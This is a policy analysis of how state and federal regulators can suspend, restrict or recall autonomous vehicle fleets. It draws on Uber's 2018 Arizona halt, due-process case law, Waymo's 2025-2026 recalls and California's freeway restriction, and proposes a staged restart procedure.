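On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Eight days later, Governor Doug Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that he had directed the Arizona Department of Transportation to suspend the company's ability to test and operate autonomous vehicles on public roads. Ducey referred to the video of the crash that police had released and said Uber had failed to put public safety first.

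Ducey could act quickly because he did not have to follow a procedure like those in California and Texas. Arizona did not require a permit for tests with a human operator, so he had no permit rules to apply and no notice period to wait out. He took eight days, while California's DMV took 22 to suspend Cruise, but Arizona had the easier case. Everyone knew within a day that Uber's car had killed someone, whereas the DMV had to find out that Cruise's car had dragged the pedestrian. Uber had also stopped its tests in every city before Ducey wrote, so his order took no cars off the road, but it meant that Uber could no longer decide for itself when to restart in Arizona.

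The letter did not offer Uber a hearing or specify what Uber would have to prove to get its cars back on the road. Uber closed its Arizona test programme that May without contesting the order. To return, Uber would have had to negotiate with the governor's office. Other companies could not have learned from the letter how to avoid a similar order.

An order from a politician also depends on that politician's willingness to give it. In December 2016, California's DMV cancelled the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, and Ducey publicly welcomed them. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later found that Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to Herzberg's death. The governor's power to stop Uber was useful after the crash, but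 before it, nobody in the state had been checking whether the tests were safe enough to continue.

Arizona wrote its requirements for driverless cars into statute in 2021, so the 2018 order is better evidence of how a political halt works than of what Arizona would do now.

### Halting first and holding the hearing afterwards

The US Constitution forbids states from taking away property without due process of law, and this protects companies as well as people. Courts generally treat a permit as property if the holder can lose it only for specified reasons. Due process usually means notice and a chance to respond before the loss, but a summary suspension takes effect first, and the holder gets notice and a chance to respond afterward.

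The Supreme Court explained when a government may do this in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after concluding from written records that he was no longer disabled, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court ruled against him. It weighed three considerations:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much more procedure would help
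- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

For a driverless fleet, the first consideration favours the company, which loses revenue every day the fleet is stopped and may never recover it. Eldridge, by contrast, would have received back payments if he had won his later hearing. The second consideration depends on the evidence. Clear video of cars in closed lanes leaves little doubt about what happened, but an agency can easily be wrong about the cause, or about whether a software update has fixed it. The third consideration is the state's best argument for acting first, because someone could be killed if the state waits a month.

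Barry v. Barchi (1979) is a closer match because it concerned a suspended licence. New York's racing authorities suspended John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, for 15 days after a test found a drug in one of his horses. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing because the test gave it good reason to believe he was at fault. But the state also had to guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, and New York's law set no deadline for one. The law also gave officials up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so Barchi could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on whether he deserved it.

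The Court did not say how many days count as prompt. California gives a company five days to request a hearing and gives the DMV 21 days from the request to hold it. If Waymo had received the freeway order on 11 November and requested a hearing on the last possible day, the DMV would have had until 7 December to hold it. The cars would have stayed off the freeways in the meantime.

When the DMV gives 30 days' notice of an order, delay favours the company. The DMV must postpone the order if it has not held a requested hearing and reached a decision by the date the order is due to take effect.

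California's deadline deals with only half of the problem in Barchi's case, because the rules set no separate deadline for the decision after a suspension hearing. They do refer back to the procedure for refused applications, which allows 30 days. If that limit applies, a company could wait 56 days from an immediate order to a ruling. A court might find this too long, especially if the evidence of danger was weak. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, also conducts the hearing, so the agency reviews its own order. Texas gives companies a more independent hearing.

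A company may prefer to end the halt without a hearing by satisfying the DMV that it has fixed the fault, but it still needs the hearing if it thinks the DMV's finding was wrong.

Under Barchi's case, a state with good evidence of danger can stop the cars first and hold a prompt hearing afterwards. The Texas legislature chose to give companies more protection than the Constitution requires, which makes the state slower to act. In 2018, Uber might have struggled to claim even the right to a prompt hearing in Arizona, because it held no permit for the state to take away.

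These hearings protect companies. The DMV's rules do not offer one to people who think the agency should have ordered a halt, but those people can complain to the agency or go to court. In August 2026, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to overturn the DMV's rules on driverless heavy trucks, arguing that the process for adopting them was flawed (Teamsters, 2026). A win could keep the trucks off the road without any finding that a particular company's trucks were dangerous.

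### The three states compared

| State | Who can halt | Test | Hearing | What cities may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV for the cars; CPUC for paid passenger service | DMV: unreasonable risk, with 30 days' notice, or imminent hazard, at once. CPUC: a breach of the statute, the permit or a commission order | DMV: before a 30-day order takes effect, if the company asks within ten days; within 21 days of a request after an immediate order | Order cars out of an emergency area; police can send the DMV notices of apparent traffic violations |
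| Texas | Texas DMV | The car is not in safe condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury | Within 60 days of the final determination, or the halt ends automatically | Enforce traffic law, but not regulate the cars |
| Arizona, in 2018 | The governor, through the Department of Transportation | The governor's own judgement of public safety | None offered | No part in the halt; Tempe's police investigated the crash |

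## Using the federal recall power

A state can halt a fleet only within its own borders, while a federal recall covers every affected car in the country, including those in states that never required a permit. But Congress designed recalls for manufacturers that sell cars to the public, and the law lets NHTSA require a manufacturer to fix a car, not require anyone to stop driving it.

### From a complaint to a court order

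NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for safety defects in vehicles already on the road. If a manufacturer resists throughout, a case goes through eight steps:

1. A complaint, crash report or news story alerts the office.
2. Investigators open a preliminary evaluation. They ask the manufacturer for data and look for similar incidents.
3. If the problem still looks serious, they begin an engineering analysis, which can include inspections and tests.
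4. NHTSA asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles.
5. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA makes an initial decision that the vehicles have a safety defect. It sends the manufacturer its reasons and publishes a notice.
6. The manufacturer and any other interested person can respond with evidence and arguments.
7. NHTSA makes a final decision. If it still finds a defect, it orders the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect.
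8. If the manufacturer disobeys, the Attorney General can sue in federal court.

Two investigations of Waymo show how a case can start. NHTSA opened one in October 2025 because of a news report about a car that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It opened another in January 2026 because of a crash report under its standing order (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

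The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires an initial decision, a chance for the manufacturer to respond and a final order. Few cases reach a final order, because a manufacturer that expects to lose usually prefers to run its own recall. But one that expects to win can hold out for years. In 1983, the government sued General Motors to force a recall over the brakes in its 1980 X-cars. The company won at trial in 1987 and again on appeal in 1988.

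While a case like this is in court, NHTSA can order the manufacturer under *49 USC 30121* to send owners a provisional notice describing the defect and the risk, so that they can decide whether to keep driving. This does little for a robotaxi fleet, because the manufacturer of the driving system often owns the cars too, so a company like Waymo would be notifying itself.

### Whether NHTSA can stop a fleet at once

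NHTSA cannot order a fleet off the road immediately under the recall law. It must hear the manufacturer before making a final decision, and even a final order only requires the manufacturer to give notice and provide a remedy. Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, the remedy for a defective vehicle is to repair it, replace it or refund its price. The owner may keep driving it in the meantime.

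A court can act faster, but the government needs grounds to go to court. The U.S. Code's *Actions by the Attorney General* covers violations of vehicle safety law, and the sale of new vehicles with a defect that the manufacturer has reported or NHTSA has formally found. A company that is answering NHTSA's questions on time may not have violated the law yet. A ban on sales also works much better against a carmaker than against a taxi company that already owns its cars.

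Since 2016, federal law has generally required a company that rents out 35 or more cars to stop renting a recalled car within 24 hours of receiving the recall notice, or within 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its cars. The company can resume renting the car once it is repaired or, if no repair is available yet, once the company has taken any interim steps in the notice that remove the risk. The law applies to cars "rented without a driver", which Congress used to mean cars that the customer drives, so a court would probably not apply it to robotaxi rides.

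The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking and bus companies, has the emergency power that NHTSA lacks. If it finds a violation that poses an imminent hazard, federal law requires it to order the vehicle out of service or the company to stop all or part of its operations. An imminent hazard is a condition that substantially increases the likelihood of serious injury or death if it continues. The order may be no broader than necessary to end the hazard, and the company is entitled to a review within ten days.

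The motor carrier agency's power generally covers vehicles that weigh more than 10,000 pounds or carry more than eight people for pay. The agency could therefore stop a company's driverless heavy trucks nationwide in a day if it could tie the danger to a violation of its rules. No federal agency could do the same to a fleet of five-seat taxis with the same fault.

### How long investigations take

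NHTSA's investigations usually take longer than the agency intends. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that 26 of 27 investigations in a sample from 2018 and 2019 missed their targets, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Adding eight investigations from 2021 brought the total to 33 of 35, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take*. Staff had not followed the procedures for evaluating risk in any of those eight. The inspector general's audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), made 12 recommendations, and NHTSA had not completed any of them when the audit was published.

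The audit is old and mostly covers ordinary cars, which have thousands of separate owners. An investigation of a robotaxi fleet could be quicker, since one company has all the driving logs. But the preliminary evaluation in the school bus case took 385 days. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2025 and sent Waymo detailed questions on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It closed the evaluation without deciding whether the cars were safe around school buses, and opened a new investigation into whether Waymo's fix had worked.

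### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has started its recalls itself. In each case, it had replaced the software or limited the cars' operation before it filed the recall.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | State of the remedy when Waymo filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | New software since a November 2024 release |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software in every car since 17 November |
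| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drove since 20 April; permanent remedy in development |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | No freeway driving since 19 May; new software still to come |
| November 2026, two recalls | Entering closed freeway lanes; failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Closed lanes: freeway driving stopped, remedy in development. Hand signals: new software since 6 November |

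The first row comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The vehicle count in the last row comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The counts rise with fleet size because the cars share software. They don't measure how many cars malfunctioned, which was often fewer than twenty.

#### School buses

The school bus fault came from a software update, released in August 2025, that changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

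Waymo traced the first known case of its cars illegally passing a school bus to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall after comparing the cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. By then, police had issued 12 citations for illegal passes by Waymo's cars, but Waymo reported no collisions.

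Waymo's chronology lists no limits on driving near school buses while it worked on the fix, and federal law did not require any. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the times when children were boarding and leaving buses.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a completed recall was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier evaluation happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which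 adds that the total number of incidents is not public.

Without that total, it is hard to tell how badly the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the cars drove with the fix for almost a year. Suppose the fix had cut illegal passes from 12 a month to three. There would have been 24 in the two months before the fix and 36 in the year after it, so most would have happened after the fix even though it had greatly reduced the monthly rate. NHTSA's finding shows that the cars kept passing school buses, but not that the fix was useless. The agency also took almost a year after the fix to start investigating whether it had worked.

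#### Construction zones

The June 2026 recall followed two sets of incidents. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones around closed lanes. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

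Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. Its safety board met on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) on 17 June, 29 days after the cars had left the freeway. The cars kept operating on surface streets throughout, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026).

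The new software made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before it finished updating the fleet. Recall law did not require Waymo to first prove to NHTSA that the software worked.

Waymo's earlier fix didn't work well enough. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. California's freeway restriction took effect on 11 November. Waymo filed its new recall on 19 November while still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims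 Journal, 2026).

### Why a recalled fleet can stay in service

Waymo can carry out a software recall without sending a car to a repair shop. The remedy is complete once every car has the updated software, which sometimes happens before the recall has a number.

A software fault may also be dangerous only in certain conditions. If cars misread flooded roads, a company can keep them away from places likely to flood and run them everywhere else. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company imposed such limits the same day an empty car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, four days before it decided on a recall.

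Limiting how the cars operate is safe if the company has understood the fault correctly. If it thinks its cars only ignore signs on closed ramps, but they also misread cones, its limits will cover too little. NHTSA's recall form lists "Do Not Drive" among the advisories to consumers, but this is only advice, and a company with a robotaxi fleet would be giving it to itself.

A recall filed after the fix still has some value because it puts the cause and the number of cars on the public record, which gives a state evidence for its own order. It also gives NHTSA a specific promise to check, as in the school bus query.

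### Exemptions from vehicle standards

NHTSA has more control over cars that need its permission. Manufacturers normally certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and sell them without prior approval, though the agency can investigate afterwards. But a car without pedals or a steering wheel may not meet standards written for human drivers, so its manufacturer may need NHTSA's permission to sell it.

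A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Under the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022), the main exemption for new designs covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years at a time, and NHTSA can attach conditions. Separate exemptions cover research and demonstrations. NHTSA can withdraw permission if the vehicles no longer serve the public interest, so an exemption works a little like a state permit that applies nationwide.

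NHTSA has used this kind of permission to halt a driverless service in several states at once. In February 2020, a passenger on a low-speed EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, was hurt when it braked suddenly. EasyMile, a French company, had imported its shuttles under a federal exemption, and NHTSA suspended their passenger service in ten states within days, without having to prove a defect first.

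Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, initially certified its own car, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA investigated the certification, then closed the case in August 2025 when it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the cars. Another exemption followed in 2026.

Tesla certified its Cybercab without an exemption and began carrying paying passengers in a small number of the cars in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. The Cybercab has no permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA said in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine how far Tesla had relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to the car.

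The investigation did not stop the service. If NHTSA concludes that the Cybercab breaks a standard, it must issue an initial decision, allow a response and then issue a final order, as it would for a defect. The remedy would be harder than for Waymo's recalls, because Tesla could not add a brake pedal through a software update. NHTSA is rewriting some of the standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but the current ones apply until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

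Federal rules give companies a perverse incentive to certify their own designs rather than ask for an exemption. A company that asks for an exemption accepts a limit on the number of its cars and gives NHTSA a quick way to stop them. If it certifies its own design instead, it avoids both, and NHTSA has to prove the certification wrong while the cars keep running.

Standards on how the cars drive would change the recall power more than exemptions do. In July 2026, NHTSA warned companies about driverless cars' behaviour around emergency responders, and it plans federal rules on how the cars behave. A warning does not take a car off the road, but if a rule required cars to stay clear of fire hoses, NHTSA could order a recall by showing that they broke the rule, without proving that each kind of mistake was an unreasonable risk. It would still have to hear the company before ordering one.

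### National reach and speed

Only a recall can legally require a remedy in every state. Waymo's construction zone incidents began in Phoenix and continued in the Bay Area, and its school bus incidents happened in Atlanta and Austin. California could not have ordered a fix for cars in Atlanta, and until May 2026 Texas had no permit to suspend. A single national remedy also prevents a company from running corrected software in a strict state and faulty software elsewhere.

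Supporters of relying on recalls can also point out that Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the flooding and of the incidents on 18 May, faster than California's DMV has acted in any of its best-known cases. The prospect of a federal investigation may be one reason Waymo moved so quickly. A company that knows its cars better than any regulator can also restrict them more precisely, with fewer needless halts.

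This argument depends on the company's willingness to stop. In autumn 2025, Waymo fixed its school bus fault in a few weeks but reported no limits on its cars in the meantime. A year later, its cars entered closed lanes for more than a month before California barred them from the state's freeways. In both cases, NHTSA could not have ordered the cars to stop while it investigated, however clear the video was.

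A recall can therefore get a known fault fixed everywhere, but it is a poor way to protect people in the days when nobody is sure of the cause. If a robotaxi fleet has no exemption, the order to stop during those days has to come, in practice, from a state with an emergency power. That order protects only people on the state's own roads, unless the company chooses to extend the stop elsewhere.

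## Deciding how much to stop and when to restart

A state that can halt a fleet at once must also decide how much of the service to stop and what the company must prove before restarting. Since April 2026, California's DMV has been able to order partial halts, and in November it used this power to take Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways.

### Why having only one order makes a regulator hesitate

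In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to expand its paid service to 24 hours a day. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The mildest action the DMV could order at the time was a suspension. Instead of suspending the permit, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

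A full suspension can do more harm than good if the danger turns out to be small, so a regulator with no other option needs strong evidence before it acts. Suppose that suspending a fleet would do half as much harm, through lost rides and crashes by the human drivers who take over the trips, as the accident it might prevent. The suspension is then worthwhile only if the accident is more than 50% likely. A restriction that could prevent the same accident with a tenth of the suspension's harm would be worthwhile at any likelihood above 5%. Regulators cannot measure these quantities this precisely, but a less harmful order lets them act on weaker evidence.

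The Cruise agreement was a limited halt of this kind, but the DMV needed Cruise's consent, and the threat of suspension presumably helped to get it. A smaller fleet reduces some dangers more than others. Half as many cars will probably block about half as many fire engines, but every remaining car runs the same software. Cruise was still running the reduced fleet when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian that October.

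The DMV ordered a full halt for Pony.ai over a fault that turned out to be narrow. NHTSA traced the company's October 2021 crash to tiny rounding errors, which could make a diagnostic check wrongly indicate that the car had lost track of its location and shut down the driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA saw no need to take the three affected cars off the road permanently. The DMV could not have known straight after the crash how narrow the fault was, but the argument for a full halt weakened once investigators had found the cause. Under the current rules, the DMV could then replace the halt with a safety driver requirement.

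The DMV also suspended Pony.ai a second time, apparently over safety violations involving its test drivers. The committee's chronology is muddled, but if the test drivers were the problem, requiring one in every car would have helped little. The DMV reinstated the permit at the end of the year, and Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California.

How much a regulator should stop depends on what it knows about the fault. If the cars fail only in heavy rain, the regulator can keep them off the road in heavy rain. If the trouble comes from having too many cars on the road, a cap on the fleet should help. But if the fault could appear anywhere, like Cruise's programmed pullover after a collision, no limit on area or hours will contain it, and the regulator has to require a human driver in every car or suspend the permit. Suspension is also the better choice when a company has misled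 the regulator, because a partial halt usually relies on the company's account of where the danger lies.

One risk of partial halts is that a regulator reluctant to confront a popular company may order a restriction when it should order a suspension. California's rules reserve restrictions for circumstances that "do not require a full suspension or revocation", but they leave that judgement to the DMV without giving it a test to apply.

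### The tools in the April 2026 rules

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives separate powers to the DMV, emergency officials and police officers, and only the DMV can restrict a permit.

| Tool | Who can trigger it | What the company must do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | DMV | Stay within limits on fleet size, area, road type, speed, weather or hours, or put a person in each car | After 30 days' notice, or at once on emergency grounds |
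| Emergency zone | Emergency response officials | Direct its cars to leave or avoid the area | Within two minutes |
| Emergency call | Emergency response officials, by phone or through the car's voice link | Connect them to staff who know the car's situation and can get it stopped or moved | Within 30 seconds |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police officers | Send the notice to the DMV | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
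| Preliminary information notice | DMV | Supply the incident data it requests | In a reasonable time, or sooner if the DMV suspects an imminent hazard |

The emergency zone works quickly only if an official has arranged to use it beforehand. A company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information after an official asks to start using the system, so a fire department that first asks on the day of a fire may not be able to send an order that day. The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars, and the cars may take much longer to leave.

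Since 1 July 2026, emergency crews have had the right to an answer from the company within 30 seconds. Its remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. This could save a fire crew several minutes, but the official's order covers only that car, not the rest of the fleet.

A notice of noncompliance does not stop any cars. It carries no set penalty, and the Assembly committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with one. *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (Rodriguez, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He thinks what matters is what happens after the notice.

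After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company must forward it to the DMV. The officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department might not know if a notice went missing. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to both the company and the DMV.

A city or a member of the public can start the process indirectly. Any "credible report" about an incident, including one on a public website, can lead the DMV to issue a preliminary information notice. The DMV can then ask for every incident of the same type, the causes, the software versions and any videos. If the company does not answer, the DMV can suspend its permit with 30 days' notice. This power is useful when a fleet has a rare fault, because the DMV can find out whether an online video shows an isolated mistake or a recurring one.

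### Waymo leaves the freeways and returns

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving because of the April 2026 incidents in Phoenix, then let the cars return to freeways. After that, on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area.

A passenger in one car wrote online that it "blasted through cones", swerved and sped away from the police. They also posted a video that appeared to show a remote operator taking over before the incident, according to SFist (2026). If that account is right, human involvement did not keep the car out of danger.

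Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Two days later, the company confirmed the pause and said it expected to resume "soon", according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

The DMV's role in this pause isn't entirely clear. In November, a DMV spokesperson told KQED that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had followed the May incidents, which could suggest that the department ordered them. But Waymo said it had restricted its freeway driving voluntarily, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*, and in its recall report to NHTSA, the company attributed the decision to its own committee. Waymo probably imposed the restriction itself after informing regulators.

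NHTSA's recall report also lists less prominent changes that Waymo made besides the main software fix in June. The company improved how it identified planned construction zones and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one. It also improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but it did not bring back public freeway rides until 29 July. It started in Phoenix and planned to add Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area soon after. Passengers had to join an interest list and wait for approval, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The cars returned to all of Waymo's freeway areas, including those with construction.

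### The November restriction

Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by October. On 5 November, three of them entered the construction closure on US 101. The next day, a Waymo car came upon the police traffic break on Interstate 280. Potter reported that it tried to pass the police vehicles holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely online.

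The DMV imposed the freeway restriction on 11 November, six days after the construction incident. In 2023, it had taken 22 days to suspend Cruise. Acting quickly was a little easier this time, because anyone could watch the traffic break online, whereas in 2023 the DMV had to work out what Cruise had left out. Waymo's cars had also entered closed lanes at least eight times since 1 October. State and federal rules did not require crash reports when the cars hit nothing, so the DMV may not have known about all of these entries.

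Waymo voluntarily paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo did not say how long the pause would last.

The DMV's order did not become public until 17 November. The department's rules require a company to tell the owners of affected cars about a restriction, but Waymo owns its whole fleet, so that notice could not alert anyone outside the company. The rules do not require the DMV to publish a restriction by any deadline or to tell other states. For six days, a regulator in Arizona or Texas might not have known that California had found the same service to be an imminent hazard.

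Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt on US 101. The DMV considered them a recurring problem. The department has the better argument, since the entries had continued through several months of fixes and road workers were in danger whether or not a car had hit one. Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have announced a restart by early December.

Keeping the cars off freeways also makes some trips longer, and the cars spend more time on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. During the pause in May, some riders said they had switched to services such as Uber, where a human usually drives. Protecting people working in closed lanes justifies these drawbacks, but they are a reason to end the restriction once the cars are ready.

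### Why the fix failed and what the DMV wants now

In June, Waymo itself decided that its cars were ready to return. Its safety board reviewed the fault, and a company committee had required Waymo to identify and address the root causes before the restriction could be lifted. Because Waymo had paused voluntarily, it did not need the DMV's approval to restart.

Waymo's June fix was also limited to improving how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones, but police can hold back traffic anywhere on a freeway. It is not clear whether this limit caused the incident on Interstate 280. Still, the DMV now wants evidence that goes beyond the June fix as Waymo described it. According to MyNewsLA, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they could meet on freeways. The DMV will review the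 evidence and decide.

This is an improvement because the company no longer judges its own repair. But the DMV has not published a measure of success. The company submits data "describing how the deficiencies precipitating the restriction have been addressed", and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied. The rules do not require test miles, an updated safety case or a gradual return.

A company that wants to add freeways to its permit for the first time needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of autonomous testing. It is strange that the formal standard is lower for a company returning to freeways after its cars have repeatedly endangered people there. The DMV can ask for more than the minimum, but it isn't required to.

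The mileage requirement would not be enough by itself. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of about 61,000 a day. At that rate, it could cover 25,000 miles in less than half a day, and many of those miles might have no closed lanes.

A more relevant statistic comes from Waymo, which said after the May incidents that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, SFist reported. That figure appears to include city streets. If 1,000 of those daily passages were on freeways, eight entries in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November would be about one failure in 4,600 passages, which is rare enough that the car would look safe in almost any short trial.

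To show with 95% confidence that a new fix had cut the failure rate to below a tenth of that, or one in 46,000, Waymo would need about 138,000 passages without a failure, which would take more than four months at 1,000 a day. This estimate uses the statistical rule of thumb that, after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the failures are not independent. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on a single day in May, so one unusual work site can cause many cars to fail even if they have handled thousands of ordinary sites. A few good weeks in summer could not have proved that Waymo had solved the problem. The DMV needs tests that focus on unusual closures.

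### A restart in stages

The DMV could use five stages, each of which puts the public at slightly more risk than the last:

| Stage | What may drive on freeways | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diagnosis | No driverless cars | A list of every known entry into closed lanes, with its cause and software version, which the DMV checks against police and road crews' records |
| 2. Simulation and track tests | No driverless cars | The new software handles every recorded incident correctly, plus variations that the DMV chooses and the company has not seen |
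| 3. Test drivers | Cars with a trained driver at the wheel | An agreed number of passages past real closures and traffic breaks without the driver having to prevent a dangerous mistake |
| 4. Small driverless fleet | A limited number of cars in one region, without passengers | An agreed period without an entry into closed lanes |
| 5. Paid service | Cars with passengers, in one more region at a time | Six months in which the company reports every entry to the DMV within a day, and the number stays below a limit set in advance |

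The unseen variations in the second stage matter because a company can adjust its software until it passes every test it knows about. The DMV might move the cones, remove a warning sign, put a truck in front of the car or have a police vehicle weave across the lanes. It could hire outside experts to design these tests, as its rules already allow it to do for reviewing safety cases.

Waymo's return in July was also gradual, but the company staged it by city and by passenger. An interest list limits how many people can ride on a freeway, which helps manage demand but does much less to protect road workers. Any car that enters the closed lanes endangers them, whether or not it has a passenger, so a limit on the number of cars would protect them more directly.

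The company also needs to know what happens if a car fails during the restart. In the fourth stage, a single entry into a work zone should send the fleet back to test drivers. That rule would be hard to defend once full service resumes, because human drivers also enter work zones and a large enough fleet will eventually make some mistakes. At that point, the DMV should compare how often the cars and human drivers enter work zones. It should also look separately for clusters, since several cars making the same mistake at one site suggests a shared fault.

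Strict rules give a company a reason to overlook its own failures. The DMV should therefore check the company's reports against police notices, complaints from road crews and the logs of the company's remote staff. It should treat a concealed entry much more seriously than a reported one.

The DMV could probably follow this procedure without new legislation. It can already limit the fleet, the area and the hours, and require a test driver, so it could replace the freeway restriction with progressively milder ones. The main drawback is that the procedure is slow. The last stage alone takes six months, although passengers could use the freeways during it.

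A company could still avoid the procedure by pausing voluntarily. The DMV could prevent this by issuing its own restriction while the cars are off the road. It must give 30 days' notice of an ordinary restriction, and Waymo's pause in 2026 lasted 37 days before the cars began to return, although a hearing could have delayed the order. Once Waymo filed its recall in June, the DMV could also have acted immediately, citing the open recall.

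If the DMV did this every time, companies might become slower to pause. A gentler approach would be to leave the pause voluntary but require the company to send its evidence to the DMV two weeks before restarting. The DMV could then issue an order if the evidence was poor.

### When stopping is dangerous

During the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the Assembly committee. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

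The number is of stops, and one car may have stopped many times. The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depots, and Waymo has since updated them to handle blackouts better. But an order to stop every car immediately could cause even more trouble, especially during a disaster, when fire engines and ambulances most need clear streets.

Remote staff could not clear a whole fleet quickly. In February 2026, Waymo had 70 assistants for 3,000 cars. If each car needed two minutes of an assistant's time, the last one would wait almost an hour and a half. Any car that a person had to collect would take longer.

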